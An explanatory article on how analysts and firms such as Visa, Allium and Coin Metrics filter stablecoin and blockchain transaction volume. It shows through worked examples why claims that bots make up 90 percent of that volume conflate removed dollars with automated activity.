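# Measuring how much stablecoin and on-chain transaction volume comes from bots

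## What a blockchain records and what counts as a bot

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer pegs to an ordinary currency, typically at one US dollar per token (*Stablecoins and (Non)Crypto Shocks*, 2026, on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics). Stablecoins move on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in matching copies. Anyone can read these ledgers and add up the transfers. Batra, Zevin and colleagues (2026) put the 2025 total at about $62 trillion in *Stablecoin Payments*, a white paper by the Boston Consulting Group and the data provider Allium. This figure is gross volume, the dollar total of every recorded transfer, including wages, trades, and transfers between a company's own accounts.

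Much of this traffic comes from bots, meaning software that sends transactions without a person approving each one. The amount is disputed, partly because studies have measured different things. Payment companies, consultancies, central-bank researchers and academics have all tried to reduce the gross total to a more meaningful figure, usually called adjusted volume. The term has no fixed definition, because it means whatever remains after filtering, and filters differ. The volume a filter removes is also not the same as bot volume, because of how the ledger works.

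### Addresses, contracts and transfers

An address is an account on a blockchain. Its owner signs instructions with a secret number called the private key. The network checks the signature and the balance but not who or what produced the signature, so it accepts instructions from a script just as it does from a person. Addresses are free to create. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) notes that a single owner sometimes controls tens of millions of Bitcoin addresses. Conversely, one exchange address may hold the coins of thousands of customers.

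Some addresses hold programs called smart contracts, which run when a transaction calls them. Stablecoins are themselves smart contracts, each of which keeps a table of balances. Sending a coin means calling the contract, which lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's.

A transaction is one signed instruction to the network that takes effect either in full or not at all. A transfer is one recorded movement of a token from one address to another. *The anatomy of stablecoin transactions*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements by Schär, Kosse and colleagues (2026), starts with the simplest case, in which Alice sends Bob 10 units of USDC, the second-largest dollar stablecoin. She signs one transaction; the USDC contract takes 10 from her balance, adds 10 to Bob's, and writes a log entry with three fields: Alice, Bob, 10. The entry does not record what the money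 was for. As Batra and colleagues put it, blockchains show how value moves, but the reason has to be inferred. A card payment, by contrast, carries a merchant category and the name of a legal entity, and often an invoice or purpose code.

Every transaction also uses computation. Ethereum and similar chains measure it in units called gas and charge for it. Schär and colleagues collected the 141 million Ethereum transactions that moved any of three dollar stablecoins in 2025. The median transaction used about 62,000 gas and left a single log entry, while the most gas used by any of them was 58.6 million.

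A centralised exchange, such as Binance or Coinbase, is a company that holds customers' coins and records most of their trades in its own books. The blockchain therefore shows deposits, withdrawals and transfers between the exchange's own wallets, but hardly any of the trading. A decentralised exchange (DEX) runs as smart contracts, and all its trades are public. It usually uses a liquidity pool, a contract that holds a stock of two tokens and sets the price between them by formula. A market maker is a person or program that offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. A bridge moves a token from one blockchain to another by locking or destroying it on the first and issuing a counterpart on the second.

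### One swap, several transfers

Suppose Ana has 1,000 dollars in USDC and wants ether, the native coin of Ethereum. She uses a router, a contract that sends a trade through one or more pools, and today the best path runs through USDT, the largest stablecoin. She clicks once. The amounts are invented, but the pattern is ordinary:

| From | To | Recorded transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Router | 1,000 USDC |
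| Router | First pool | 1,000 USDC |
| First pool | Second pool | 999 USDT |
| Second pool | Ana | ether worth about 998 dollars |

The three stablecoin rows are each accurate, but they all belong to one trade of 1,000 dollars, and adding them up gives 2,999 dollars of gross volume. One way to avoid this overcounting is to count only the largest stablecoin amount in each transaction, as Visa does on its public dashboard of stablecoin activity, which gives 1,000 dollars here.

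That fixes only the double counting. Ana has not paid anyone. She has converted what she owned into another form, minus fees. No bot was involved either, since a person started the transaction and the contracts ran only because she called them. Real routes can be far longer than hers. Some of the transactions that Schär and colleagues studied produced more than 2,000 log entries. Transactions more complicated than a single transfer made up less than a third of the total but contained nearly 60 percent of stablecoin transfers.

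### A share of what?

A claim that bots make up 80 percent of activity means little unless we know whether activity is measured in dollars, transfers, transactions, addresses or gas. The choice can change the percentage considerably, as an imaginary day on a small blockchain shows.

On this day, 980 people each make one payment of 100 dollars. One bot takes out 20 flash loans of 1 million dollars each. A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, so each one leaves two large transfers, one out and one back. Another bot looks for price gaps between pools. It sends 4,000 transactions, but each time the gap has closed and the transaction ends without moving any tokens. In this example, a payment uses 50,000 gas, a flash loan 1 million, and a failed attempt 100,000.

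| Share of the day's total | Addresses | Transactions | Transfers | Dollars | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 people paying | 99.8% | 19.6% | 96.1% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Flash-loan bot | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| Gap-hunting bot | 0.1% | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 85.3% |

Bots account for nearly all of the dollar volume but very few of the addresses. The bot that searches for price gaps uses most of the chain's capacity, yet it would not show up in a study of stablecoin transfers. Gas is the more useful measure for studying congestion. Address counts are more useful for estimating how many people use the chain, though they need caution because one bot owner can create any number of addresses.

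A few large actors can largely determine total dollar volume, and they need not own much money, because a flash loan lets them borrow it for a few seconds. In *The Curious Case of USDC on Base*, written for the data firm Coin Metrics, Ved examined one liquidity pool on Base, Coinbase's low-fee blockchain. More than $100 billion of USDC passed through the pool in January 2026, while the daily net flow rarely exceeded $20 million in either direction. Five addresses accounted for about 80 percent of the activity. Some made tens of thousands of transactions a day, from which Ved reasonably infers that they were automated. On the same chain, a single flash loan moved $114 million out of a lending contract and back. Later that year, Coin Metrics' *Beneath the Trillions* (2026) put flash loans at 65 percent of all USDC volume on Ethereum.

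### Automated, non-payment and circular activity

"Bot volume" can mean that software sent the transaction, that the transaction was not a payment, or that no value reached anyone else because the money moved in a circle or never left its owner. Visa's *Making sense of stablecoins* (2024) mixes these meanings when it contrasts "inorganic activity from bots" with the "organic" payments that a consumer or business is more likely to start. Data providers call activity "organic" when it resembles ordinary use, which is a judgement about its purpose, whereas "bot" is a fact about how someone sent a transaction.

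| | Did software send it? | Was it a payment? | Did value reach someone else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script pays a company's staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An exchange sweeps customers' deposits into its main wallet | Yes | No | No |
| An arbitrage bot buys on one venue and sells on another | Yes | No | Yes, in trade |
| A person moves coins between two of her own addresses | No | No | No |

Subtracting bot transactions to find payments can remove real payments too. A payroll script is a bot by any sensible definition. It runs on a schedule and sends many transactions, but the wages it pays are real economic payments. A filter that drops the busiest addresses, as Visa's does, may drop a large employer along with the traders.

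Sweeps pose a different problem because they can be enormous. Exchanges often give each customer a separate deposit address and later gather the coins in one place. They also move their reserves around. Tom Wan, an analyst at 21Shares, pointed DL News to a single transfer of $9 billion in USDT in 2021 as an example of these internal transfers. It hardly matters whether a program or an employee sent it, because the coins had the same custodian before and after.

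Arbitrage, which means buying on one venue and selling on another to profit from a price difference, is harder to classify. The bot's counterparties receive tokens and give up others of about equal value, so ownership changes even though nobody has bought a good or a service. Whether to call that "economic" is a matter of taste. Ved argues that arbitrage helps to align prices across venues and that traders benefit. That is surely right, but it is no reason to count arbitrage as payment. If the bot financed its trade with a flash loan, the same transaction contains both a purely circular loan and a non-circular trade.

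When a person moves coins between her own addresses, the transfer should not count as money changing hands, even though a human approved it. Such transfers turned out to make up most of the recorded volume on Bitcoin.

### Bitcoin before stablecoins

Analysts met the problem on Bitcoin years before stablecoins were large, and there the main cause was bookkeeping. Bitcoin records the separate amounts, called outputs, that an address has received, rather than a running balance. The owner can only spend an output whole. Makarov and Schoar give the example of an address that has received 5, 7 and 10 bitcoins. To pay someone 8, the owner can spend the 10 and get 2 back as change, or spend all three and get 14 back. Adding up the outputs of the transaction gives 10 bitcoins in the first case and 22 in the second, although the payment is 8 in both. Wallet software handles the change whenever a person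 sends a payment, so this happens without a bot.

Counting change can greatly inflate raw volume when an address holds a large balance. *Over 75% of Bitcoin’s On–Chain Volume Doesn’t Change Hands*, by the analytics firm Glassnode, shows an address with about 119,646 bitcoins that sends 1,300 to another address and takes back the rest. The raw volume is about 119,646 bitcoins, but subtracting the change leaves 1,300. Glassnode then worked out that both addresses had the same owner, which reduces the volume to zero.

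Change also accumulates along a peeling chain, in which an owner pays a small piece out of a large balance, sends the remainder to a fresh address, pays another piece from there, and so on until nothing is left. Hackers do this to hide their tracks, but Makarov and Schoar found that exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken do it routinely. Coin Metrics' *On the difficulty of estimating on-chain transaction volume* describes a related case from late December 2017 on Verge, a minor coin that works like Bitcoin. One address with about $23 million kept sending out small sums, and each payment added nearly the whole $23 million to Verge's apparent volume as change. That volume reached some $22 billion in a day and briefly passed Bitcoin's. About a thousand small payments would have been enough to produce it, and although someone may well have used a script to send them, the script was not trading.

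Academics made the first serious corrections to raw transaction volume. *BlockSci* (Kalodner and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a tool for analysing blockchains, excluded two kinds of output. The first was any output sent to an address that could be linked to the sender. The second was any output that its recipient spent again within four blocks, roughly 40 minutes, because inspection showed that these were very likely one owner moving funds. Between January 2016 and July 2017, velocity, the number of times an average bitcoin changes hands in a month, was 5.4 on the naive count and 1.4 with the two rules applied. Both figures divide by the same stock of coins, so the rules removed about 74 percent of the volume. The paper acknowledges that nobody can tell how good the estimate is without a set of transactions whose real owners are known. The estimate probably still included some self-transfers,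 and it could not include payments inside an exchange's own books, which the blockchain doesn't record.

Coin Metrics at first declined to subtract anything beyond obvious change, arguing that this would turn it from a presenter of data into a curator. In June 2018, its *Introducing our adjusted transaction volume estimates* announced a daily series for Bitcoin and similar coins that removed change returned to the sending address and used the four-block rule from *BlockSci*. The firm wrote that raw figures were often off by a factor of 10 or more. It rejected a cleverer method of spotting change because someone would have had to remove the false positives by hand.

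The same announcement shows how much such a filter depends on interpretation. A large part of Ethereum's volume ran through addresses that existed for less than a day. In its earlier post, Coin Metrics had thought the most likely explanation was how exchanges deal with their customers. By June it had found that 97 percent of the volume through these addresses belonged to one connected web, decided that the web was deliberately mixing coins to obscure their origin, and removed it. Press coverage added to the confusion. Financial Advisor's *Up to Two-Thirds of Bitcoin Transactions Have No Economic Value*, which drew on Coin Metrics, listed mining pools "disbursing coins to members" among the distortions, though these payouts to the people who run the machines are rather like wages.

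Glassnode later grouped addresses by probable owner, discarded transfers within each group, and skipped addresses that only forward funds within the hour. For 2016 to 2019, its volume figure was 75.5 percent below the raw one, close to the reduction from the *BlockSci* rules. Makarov and Schoar, with data up to June 2021, traced peeling chains back to their source and concluded that only 10 percent of Bitcoin's recorded volume was real, meaning payments and other financial transfers between different parties. Timing probably explains part of the difference between their 10 percent and the roughly 25 percent left by the earlier methods. They found that an address in a peeling chain typically lasts about 10 hours, so a rule that looks only for coins spent again within the hour would usually miss it.

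They attribute the 90 percent to Bitcoin's design and users' wish for anonymity, so it should not be read as a bot share. From 2015 on, three quarters of the remaining 10 percent, the real volume, involved exchanges or firms that behaved like them, so it was not mostly shopping. That leaves about 2.5 percent of recorded volume with no such link.

Most stablecoins are on chains like Ethereum, where each address has a running balance and payments leave no change to return to the sender, so the Bitcoin rules don't apply. For these chains, Coin Metrics' *Transfer Value*, the firm's current definition of its adjusted series, counts what an account received in an hour only if its balance ended the hour different from where it began. This excludes money that merely passes through. But if the balance changes at all, everything the account received is counted, so an account that takes in $1 billion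 and pays out all but $1 of it still adds the full $1 billion. A busy liquidity pool's balance will nearly always change within the hour. Ved estimates that a single pool supplied $6.4 trillion, about a third, of the adjusted USDC volume on Base over the year to January 2026.

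## How Visa and Allium filter stablecoin volume

By April 2024, a chart comparing the yearly volume of stablecoins with that of older payment networks had circulated on social media. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers between banks, had the highest volume, followed by ACH, the American network for direct deposits and bill payments, and then Visa. Their volumes rose slowly over about ten years, while stablecoin volume grew from almost nothing to nearly match Visa's in six. Cuy Sheffield, Visa's head of crypto, objected that the comparison was incomplete. In the post that introduced Visa's public dashboard, he argued that much stablecoin traffic comes from programs that trade between venues, supply liquidity or make markets. He called these programs vital to decentralised finance (DeFi), or financial services that run as smart contracts, but he did not think their transactions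 resembled traditional settlement.

According to the chart's caption in Visa's post, the stablecoin line showed Coin Metrics' adjusted volume rather than gross volume, so Sheffield was objecting to figures that a data firm had already filtered once. Others took the growth at face value. FXStreet (2024) reported in *Could stablecoin volumes overtake Visa this quarter?* that the research firm Sacra expected stablecoins to pass Visa within the quarter, with more than $4 trillion in payments.

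Nicolle (2024) pointed out in *Nearly all stablecoin transactions are from bots and large-scale traders* that Visa is among the companies that could lose business if stablecoins catch on. That doesn't make its filter wrong, but it helps explain what the filter counts. In CoinDesk's *What Visa’s ‘Organic’ Stablecoin Report Misses* (2024), Austin Campbell, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School who once managed the fund behind a dollar stablecoin, guessed that Visa wanted a measure resembling payments between individuals or to small merchants. Such a measure has to exclude all trading, whether by programs or people.

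### The two rules of April 2024

Visa built the dashboard with Allium. The first version covered four dollar stablecoins on nine blockchains (Dolor, 2024, *Payments Giant Visa Rolls Out New Stablecoin Tool*). It used two rules to reduce gross volume.

One rule counts only the largest stablecoin amount in each transaction, which is how Ana's swap went from $2,999 to $1,000. The rule is less accurate for flash loans and batches of payments. A $1 million flash loan still adds $1 million, since the rule counts one of the two large transfers. A company that pays 200 employees $2,000 each in a single transaction adds only $2,000 instead of $400,000. Allium's *Stablecoin Volume Metrics* also defines a net version, which counts the largest net gain of a coin by any one address in the transaction. A flash loan adds almost nothing under this version, because the lender gains only its fee, but the batch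 of salaries still counts as $2,000. Visa's dashboard uses the simpler version.

The other rule, which Visa called the "inorganic user filter", counted a transaction only if the sending address had made fewer than 1,000 stablecoin transactions and moved less than $10 million in the past 30 days. A thousand transactions in 30 days is about 33 a day, more than most people would approve by hand. The dollar limit also excludes traders who trade rarely but in large sums. Sheffield described the rule as an attempt to remove bots. The dashboard's explanation, which crypto.news quoted, also listed "automatic transactions from large entities like centralized exchanges".

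Because this rule was based only on the sender, it would have dropped withdrawals from exchanges but kept most deposits. Withdrawals leave from an exchange's busy main wallet, while deposits come from customers, most of whom send few transactions. The rule could also count the same money twice, because when the exchange then swept a deposit into its main wallet, the sender was often a customer's deposit address with only a handful of transactions.

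Critics mostly complained about what the filter left out. DL News' *Visa says tens of billions of dollars of stablecoin transactions aren’t organic* quotes Nick van Eck, co-founder of the stablecoin startup Agora, as saying that it made no sense to exclude trading firms, which are legitimate businesses that use stablecoins. Ledger Insights argued that leaving out exchange volume understated Tether, the issuer of USDT, and made USDC look more important than it probably was. Van Eck's complaint has little force if the aim is to find payments. The point about USDT is harder to dismiss, because a filter that removes a different share of each coin's volume will distort comparisons between coins.

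### Labels since September 2024

In September 2024 Visa and Allium revised the method with Castle Island Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, and the data firm Artemis. Allium (2024) announced the collaboration on 12 September, and an appendix to Castle Island Ventures' *Stablecoins* (2024) sets out the steps. The revision kept the largest-amount rule but changed the treatment of addresses whose owner, or type of owner, Allium thought it knew.

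Labels let a filter catch transfers that activity counts miss. With both ends of a transfer labelled, Allium could remove sweeps from deposit addresses into an exchange's main wallet, and transfers between two wallets of the same exchange. It could also remove bots known to pursue maximal extractable value (MEV), which is profit from choosing, inserting or ordering transactions. These bots add far more to volume than they earn. Castle Island Ventures mentions one that moved billions of dollars in the stablecoin DAI in one month, and arbitrage transactions on the Solana blockchain that use tens of millions of dollars to make less than a dollar of profit.

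Allium could sort only about half of all stablecoin transactions by type of use. The thresholds of 1,000 transactions and $10 million now applied to the other half, so the filter no longer excluded a busy address for its activity alone if Allium had given it an acceptable label.

The first dashboard left $149 billion after filtering for April 2024, whereas the new method gave $2.62 trillion for the first half of that year, or about $437 billion a month. The two figures may not cover quite the same coins, but the new rules explain more of the threefold rise than any change in how people used stablecoins does. Deposits and withdrawals at centralised exchanges made up 41 percent of adjusted volume under the new method in 2024, according to a TechFlow report that Binance (2024) carried.

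The dashboard now draws on more than 3 million labelled addresses, which Visa describes as "probabilistic determinations" of who or what is behind them. Allium's *Adjusted Volume Methodology*, which documents a separate data set on payments, explains how Allium builds such labels from its own records, public tags from block explorers (websites for browsing a blockchain), known contracts, and patterns of behaviour. Allium reports a false positive rate below 0.5 percent. This suggests that the existing labels are mostly right, but it doesn't measure how many exchanges or bots Allium has failed to label. According to the same document, an unlabelled exchange may be counted in adjusted volume, and a new decentralised exchange may go unrecognised for a while. Whether adjusted volume includes a payment processor depends on whether Allium has classed it as infrastructure.

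Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because Allium keeps its labels internal. In *Pick the chains and corridors where stablecoin payments are real*, a page for prospective customers, Allium promises that every exclusion is traceable and that institutional partners can have the thresholds adjusted. Two customers could then cite different figures for Allium's adjusted volume.

### The dashboard in November 2026

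The dashboard has grown from four coins to eleven, one of them pegged to the euro. By July 2025, the chart in Visa's updated post had a switch for showing categories of use. By November 2026 the methodology page assigned every transfer to one of these:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Payments | Goods, services, payroll, and transfers between people |
| DeFi | Swaps, loans and other dealings with labelled protocols |
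| Centralised exchange | Deposits to and withdrawals from labelled exchanges |
| Investment and trading | Short-term positions and large investment-style transfers |
| Store of value | Money that a wallet accumulates and holds |
| Minting and burning | Coins that the issuer creates or destroys |
| Short-term routing | Money that soon comes back or passes through |
| Infrastructure | Bridges, bots, MEV and similar machinery |
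| Dust | Transfers below a minimum dollar size |
| Unclassified | Everything else, including gambling |

Visa excludes exchange flows, minting and burning, and infrastructure from adjusted volume. Transfers in the other categories may be counted or excluded, because an unlabelled sender still has to stay within the thresholds. Payroll, for example, is defined as a payment, but if an unlabelled firm pays too many people in a month, the filter removes its salary payments.

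Visa's page doesn't explain how a transfer gets its category. Allium's *Payments Pipeline Overview* does give rules for a similar set of names in its own data. After removing exchange, DeFi and infrastructure traffic, Allium's software tests each remaining transfer against a series of rules and stops at the first match:

1. It classes a transfer as investment or trade if it is a very large payment between businesses, if the typical amounts are very high, or if the money soon makes a round trip.
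2. It classes a transfer as a store of value if the sum is large compared with what the recipient usually holds and receives, and little of it leaves again.
3. It classes a transfer as a real-world payment if a consumer or business is involved and the amount falls in a range typical of payments.
4. Anything left over is unclassified.

The order of the rules can change how a payment is classified. If an employee receives a $2,000 salary in a nearly empty wallet and leaves it there, the second rule could class it as savings before the third could class it as a wage. The same system sorts wallets into consumers, businesses and institutions, and treats an address that moves large sums while holding almost nothing as a consumer. Allium does this to avoid overstating business payments, but such an address may well be a program passing money along. This is a reason for caution about the claim on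 Allium's home page that 83 percent of classified volume comes from consumer wallets.

#### When exchange flows left adjusted volume

Exchange deposits and withdrawals made up 36 percent of Visa's adjusted volume for 2025, according to its *Stablecoins and the future of onchain finance* (2025), a white paper for banks with data into the second quarter of that year. Visa's methodology page of November 2026 excludes them from adjusted volume but gives no date for the change. Anyone comparing adjusted figures from before and after the change could mistake the missing exchange flows for a fall in use.

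There is a good case for the change, because moving coins to an exchange to trade them is like moving cash to a brokerage account, not making a payment. But some payments go through exchanges. The same white paper describes Felix Pago, a service for sending money from the United States to Latin America. Felix obtains USDC and sends it to Bitso, an exchange in the region, which converts it and pays the recipient in local currency. If Bitso's address has an exchange label, the current rules remove the transfer. In 2025 Visa had interpreted the exchange share as a sign that people were using local exchanges to move money. Campbell raised a related problem in 2024, telling CoinDesk that exchanges hold stablecoins to back prepaid cards, "some of which are literally Visas."

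Allium's documentation shows some of the same uncertainty. One passage of its payments method keeps withdrawals from an exchange to an individual because they might be payments. A worked example further down the page excludes them, and so does the code.

#### What "unadjusted" means

On Visa's dashboard, "unadjusted" volume now appears to mean the volume removed by the filters, not the total. The methodology page says it includes labelled exchange flows, minting and burning, infrastructure, and unlabelled addresses that exceed the thresholds. Visa also says a category can appear in adjusted volume, unadjusted volume, or both. If unadjusted volume were the total, it would include every category that appears in adjusted volume.

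Allium uses "unadjusted" for the total. On its home page, it reports $176 trillion of "unadjusted onchain volume" in its wider data set, of which it keeps $17 trillion and removes $159 trillion. A reader has to add the adjusted and unadjusted figures on Visa's dashboard to get gross volume, but adding Allium's would count $17 trillion twice.

### An invented month

A small example shows how the current rules work together. Suppose that seven things happen on a blockchain in one 30-day month, and that Allium has labelled no addresses except the exchange's. Each payment is a separate transaction, swap fees are negligible, and 5 dollars is too much to count as dust.

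| Activity | Gross volume | Adjusted volume | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes a 40-dollar purchase | $40 | $40 | Below both thresholds |
| A person swaps 1,000 dollars, recorded as three transfers | $3,000 | $1,000 | Only the largest amount counts |
| An arbitrage bot sends 3,000 transfers of 500 dollars | $1,500,000 | $0 | Over 1,000 transactions |
| A payroll firm sends 1,200 salaries of 2,000 dollars | $2,400,000 | $0 | Over 1,000 transactions |
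| A company makes one treasury payment | $12,000,000 | $0 | Over $10 million |
| A customer deposits 5,000 dollars at a labelled exchange | $5,000 | $0 | Exchange flow |
| A script pays 5 dollars 200 times | $1,000 | $1,000 | Below both thresholds |
| **Total** | **$15,909,040** | **$2,040** | |

The filter removes the arbitrage bot's transfers, as Visa intends, but they make up only about 9 percent of the removed volume. The treasury payment, which a finance director may have personally approved, makes up three quarters, and wages make up most of the rest. The script, which is also a bot, supplies almost half of the volume that remains after filtering.

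The script looks even more important on the dashboard's measure of "retail-sized" activity, which covers adjusted transactions of less than $250. In this month, the script accounts for $1,000 of the $1,040 retail-sized total. In *Assessing whether stablecoin velocity translates into economic impact*, written for Visa's own research institute, Copic (2026) acknowledges that there is no reliable way to tell whether a blockchain transaction is a purchase, and that the industry has settled on the $250 cut-off as a proxy.

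Small changes to the assumptions produce very different totals:

| Change | Adjusted volume |
|---|---|
| None | $2,040 |
| Exchange deposits still count, as they did in 2024 | $7,040 |
| The bot's owner divides its trades equally among four addresses | $1,502,040 |
| Allium labels the payroll firm as a legitimate business | $2,402,040 |
| An address must exceed both thresholds before the filter drops it | $15,902,040 |

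The last row reflects a real discrepancy between Visa's and Allium's descriptions of the filter. Visa drops an unlabelled address that exceeds either limit, and the 2024 appendix gives the same rule. Allium's description of its metric gives the example of an address with more than 1,000 transactions *and* $10 million in volume. No sender in the invented month exceeds both limits, so under that rule the bot, the payroll and the treasury payment would all stay. Loose wording is the most likely explanation, since the two companies say they agreed on the filters, but anyone rebuilding the metric from Allium's description could get a very different result.

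The example tests each sender's activity over the whole month, whereas Castle Island Ventures describes a test of the 30 days before each transaction. Under that test, the filter might count a new payroll firm's first 999 salary payments and exclude the rest.

### What the thresholds sort by

The thresholds separate busy addresses from quiet ones without identifying who or what controls them. This method can mistake a person or an ordinary company with a busy address for a bot, and it can miss a bot that stays below the thresholds.

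Changing the thresholds wouldn't solve this, because no limit on the number of transactions can keep a firm that sends 1,200 salaries and exclude a script that sends 200 small payments. A limit of 2,000 would keep the payroll firm and still exclude the arbitrage bot, but only because the bot in the example makes 3,000 transfers. A slower bot that stayed under 2,000 would also be counted. To exclude the script, Visa would have to set the limit below 200, which would exclude far more employers.

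Some of the automated traffic above the limits is also useful to people. Blockworks' *Stablecoins bots are a feature, not a bug* gives the examples of subscriptions that a customer approves once and a program then collects, interest payments to bondholders, and services that pay users' network fees. The thresholds treat an unlabelled service that sends more than 1,000 such payments a month the same as a trading bot. Bot owners can also easily stay under the limits, because new addresses are free. The split into four addresses in the table above would take a few lines of code. The thresholds would miss these bots, though labels or the routing category might still catch some of them.

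The organisations behind the filter acknowledge most of this. Visa calls its rules for unlabelled addresses "best-guess approaches" and says they are not exhaustive. Castle Island Ventures wrote that there is "no firm 'ground truth'" for adjusted volume, declined to present its estimates as authoritative, and did not claim to have found all the MEV. Allium is bolder in its marketing, stating on its home page that of the $176 trillion in its data, "$17T is real."

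## What the Visa figures show and whether 90 percent is bots

Visa's dashboard filter removed more than 90 percent of the dollar volume of stablecoin transfers in April 2024. In May, several news outlets cited Visa for the claim that bots made about 90 percent of stablecoin transactions. But Visa's figure measured dollars rather than the number of transactions, and the filter also removes activity that involves no bot. By September 2026 the removed share had fallen to 76 percent, partly because Visa had changed the filter's rules.

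### Gross and adjusted volume since 2024

The most recent pair of totals comes from Rolfe, in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion*, who reported in September 2026 that filtering reduced 30 days of volume from $4.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Earlier readings start with the dashboard's launch:

| Period | Gross volume | Adjusted volume | Removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to 24 April 2024 | $2.65 trillion | $265 billion | 90% | Visa, launch post |
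| April 2024 | $2.2 trillion | $149 billion | 93% | Nicolle |
| 12 months to spring 2025 | $33 trillion | $6.4 trillion | 81% | Visa, white paper |
| 30 days, published July 2025 | $3.9 trillion | $817.5 billion | 79% | Visa, updated post |
| 30 days, published September 2026 | $4.6 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 76% | Rolfe |

The two readings from spring 2024 share 24 of their 30 days, yet the adjusted figure for calendar April is $116 billion lower than the other. If both used the same method and data, adjusted volume in the last six days of March must have averaged at least $19 billion a day, more than twice the average for the whole 30 days. It seems more likely that the readings covered different coins, or that Allium corrected its data in between. The removed share also varied from day to day, so a difference of two or three points between readings means very little. DL News found that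 the filter cut the volume for 30 April from over $75 billion to just over $8 billion, a cut of about 89 percent, and Quartz's figures for 5 May give 91 percent.

Between April 2024 and September 2026, gross volume on the dashboard roughly doubled, while adjusted volume rose more than sevenfold. In *Stablecoin strategy*, Visa expected adjusted volume to exceed $10 trillion for 2025. The record month was June 2026, with $1.79 trillion.

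Rolfe's figure is 39 percent below that record. Quieter trading over the summer may explain the drop. But at some point Visa also stopped counting exchange deposits and withdrawals, which had made up 36 percent of adjusted volume in 2025. If Visa made that change between the two readings, it could explain nearly all of the drop.

### New rules or new behaviour

The best way to separate the effect of the new rules from a change in behaviour is to apply both versions of the filter to the same month. Published figures allow a rough version of this test. Under the revised method of September 2024, adjusted volume averaged about $437 billion a month in the first half of that year. Compared with April's gross volume of $2.2 trillion, this means the revised filter removed 80 percent of volume, whereas the original removed 93 percent. By this estimate, the new rules account for 13 of the 17 percentage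 points by which the removed share fell, and later changes account for the other four.

The result depends on the starting point. Based on the gross volume in Visa's launch post, the original filter removed 90 percent of volume and the revised filter would have removed about 84 percent, so the change in rules explains a little under half of the fall from 90 to 76 percent. Neither calculation is exact, because both use a six-month average in place of a figure for April, and the two methods may not have covered the same coins.

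Visa's white paper also suggests that the rules mattered. Visa reported that adjusted volume was 63 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about $3.9 trillion for the previous 12 months, or $327 billion a month. The first dashboard showed $149 billion for April 2024, less than half that average, even though April came near the end of those 12 months and volume was growing. Visa must have recalculated the earlier months under the new rules.

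The later decision to exclude exchange flows has the opposite effect, raising the removed share. If Rolfe's $1.1 trillion already excludes these flows, and they would otherwise have made up 36 percent of adjusted volume, as in 2025, then adding them back raises adjusted volume to about $1.7 trillion and lowers the removed share to 63 percent. Behaviour would then have changed considerably more than the published figures suggest.

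Visa could settle the question by publishing its April 2024 figures under the current rules, with the date of each rule change. It probably has the numbers, since the chart in its updated post goes back to 2017. Visa acknowledged in that post that it had made "adjustments and additions" since the launch, but it still called the filter "a simple heuristic", as it had in 2024. A reader comparing the two posts would therefore have little reason to suspect that the method had changed so much.

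### How removed dollars became bot transactions

Nicolle's Bloomberg article was fairly careful. It said that more than 90 percent of transaction *volume* did not come from genuine users, and it mentioned large-scale traders as well as bots. Other outlets dropped these qualifications. PYMNTS ran the headline "Visa: Bots Drive 90% of Stablecoin Transactions". Quartz gave inconsistent figures, writing that nearly 90 percent of tracked transactions were "not human-involved" and then that actual users initiated less than 10 percent, which would leave more than 90 percent. Visa's own wording made the confusion more likely, because its launch post called the filtered figure "bot-adjusted transfer volume".

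These reports counted everything the original filter removed as bot activity, although it also removed withdrawals from busy exchange wallets, large company payments and the double counting in swaps like Ana's. The filter also let small bots through. The bot share of April's volume was therefore probably below 93 percent, but the filter cannot show by how much.

The same reports also presented a share of dollar volume as a share of transactions. The two are easy to confuse because financial journalists often write "$2.2 trillion in transactions" when they mean the value of those transactions. But the two shares can differ widely. Visa's economists counted 1.3 billion transactions below $250 in the adjusted data for 2025, more than half of all transactions that passed the filter. Transactions of that size made up less than 1 percent of adjusted dollar volume in the 12 months to March 2025,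 according to Visa.

Exchange flows show a smaller gap in the other direction. Visa reported in 2024 that they made up 41 percent of that year's adjusted dollars but only 24 percent of adjusted transactions. Finding the bots' share of transactions requires counting the transactions bots sent, not dividing $149 billion by $2.2 trillion.

Visa's economists make a related mistake when they call the transactions that pass the filter "user-initiated", since small scripts can pass too.

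#### The European Central Bank's use of the data

In the European Central Bank's Financial Stability Review for November 2025, *Stablecoins on the rise* (Aerts, Lambert and Reinhold, 2025) also cites the dashboard for an estimate that organic retail-sized transfers make up only around 0.5 percent of volumes. It does not specify whether this is a share of gross or adjusted volume. Based on the yearly totals in Visa's white paper, 0.5 percent would be $165 billion of gross volume or $32 billion of adjusted volume.

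Visa said that retail-sized transactions made up less than 1 percent of adjusted volume, which means they totaled less than $64 billion a year. Unless small payments grew enormously within a few months, the 0.5 percent must therefore refer to adjusted volume. The same amount would be about 0.1 percent of gross volume.

In a footnote, Aerts and colleagues conclude from the data that bots and large crypto traders drive most volumes. This conclusion is safer than attributing everything to bots and may well be true, but the small retail share does not establish it. For example, a company paying a supplier $10,000 exceeds the size of a retail payment but need not be a bot or a crypto trader.

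### CEX.IO's bot shares

*Stablecoin Landscape* (Otychenko, 2025), a report for the crypto exchange CEX.IO, estimates how much of the removed volume came from bots. It puts gross volume for 2024 at $27.6 trillion and the removed share at 77 percent, and it attributes 90 percent of the removed volume to bots. Bots therefore accounted for 0.77 × 0.90, or 69 percent, of gross volume, which the report rounds to 70. The rest of the removed volume consisted of internal smart-contract transactions and transfers within exchanges.

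Otychenko does not give a test for recognising a bot. The methodology section names eight data providers, including Visa and Allium, and lists bot-driven activity as one of three exclusions from adjusted volume. The bot category probably combines addresses that Allium has labelled as bots with unlabelled addresses that exceed Visa's limits. If so, it also includes businesses that exceed those limits. In the invented month described earlier, this method would count $15.9 million as bot volume, although $12 million of that was a single treasury payment.

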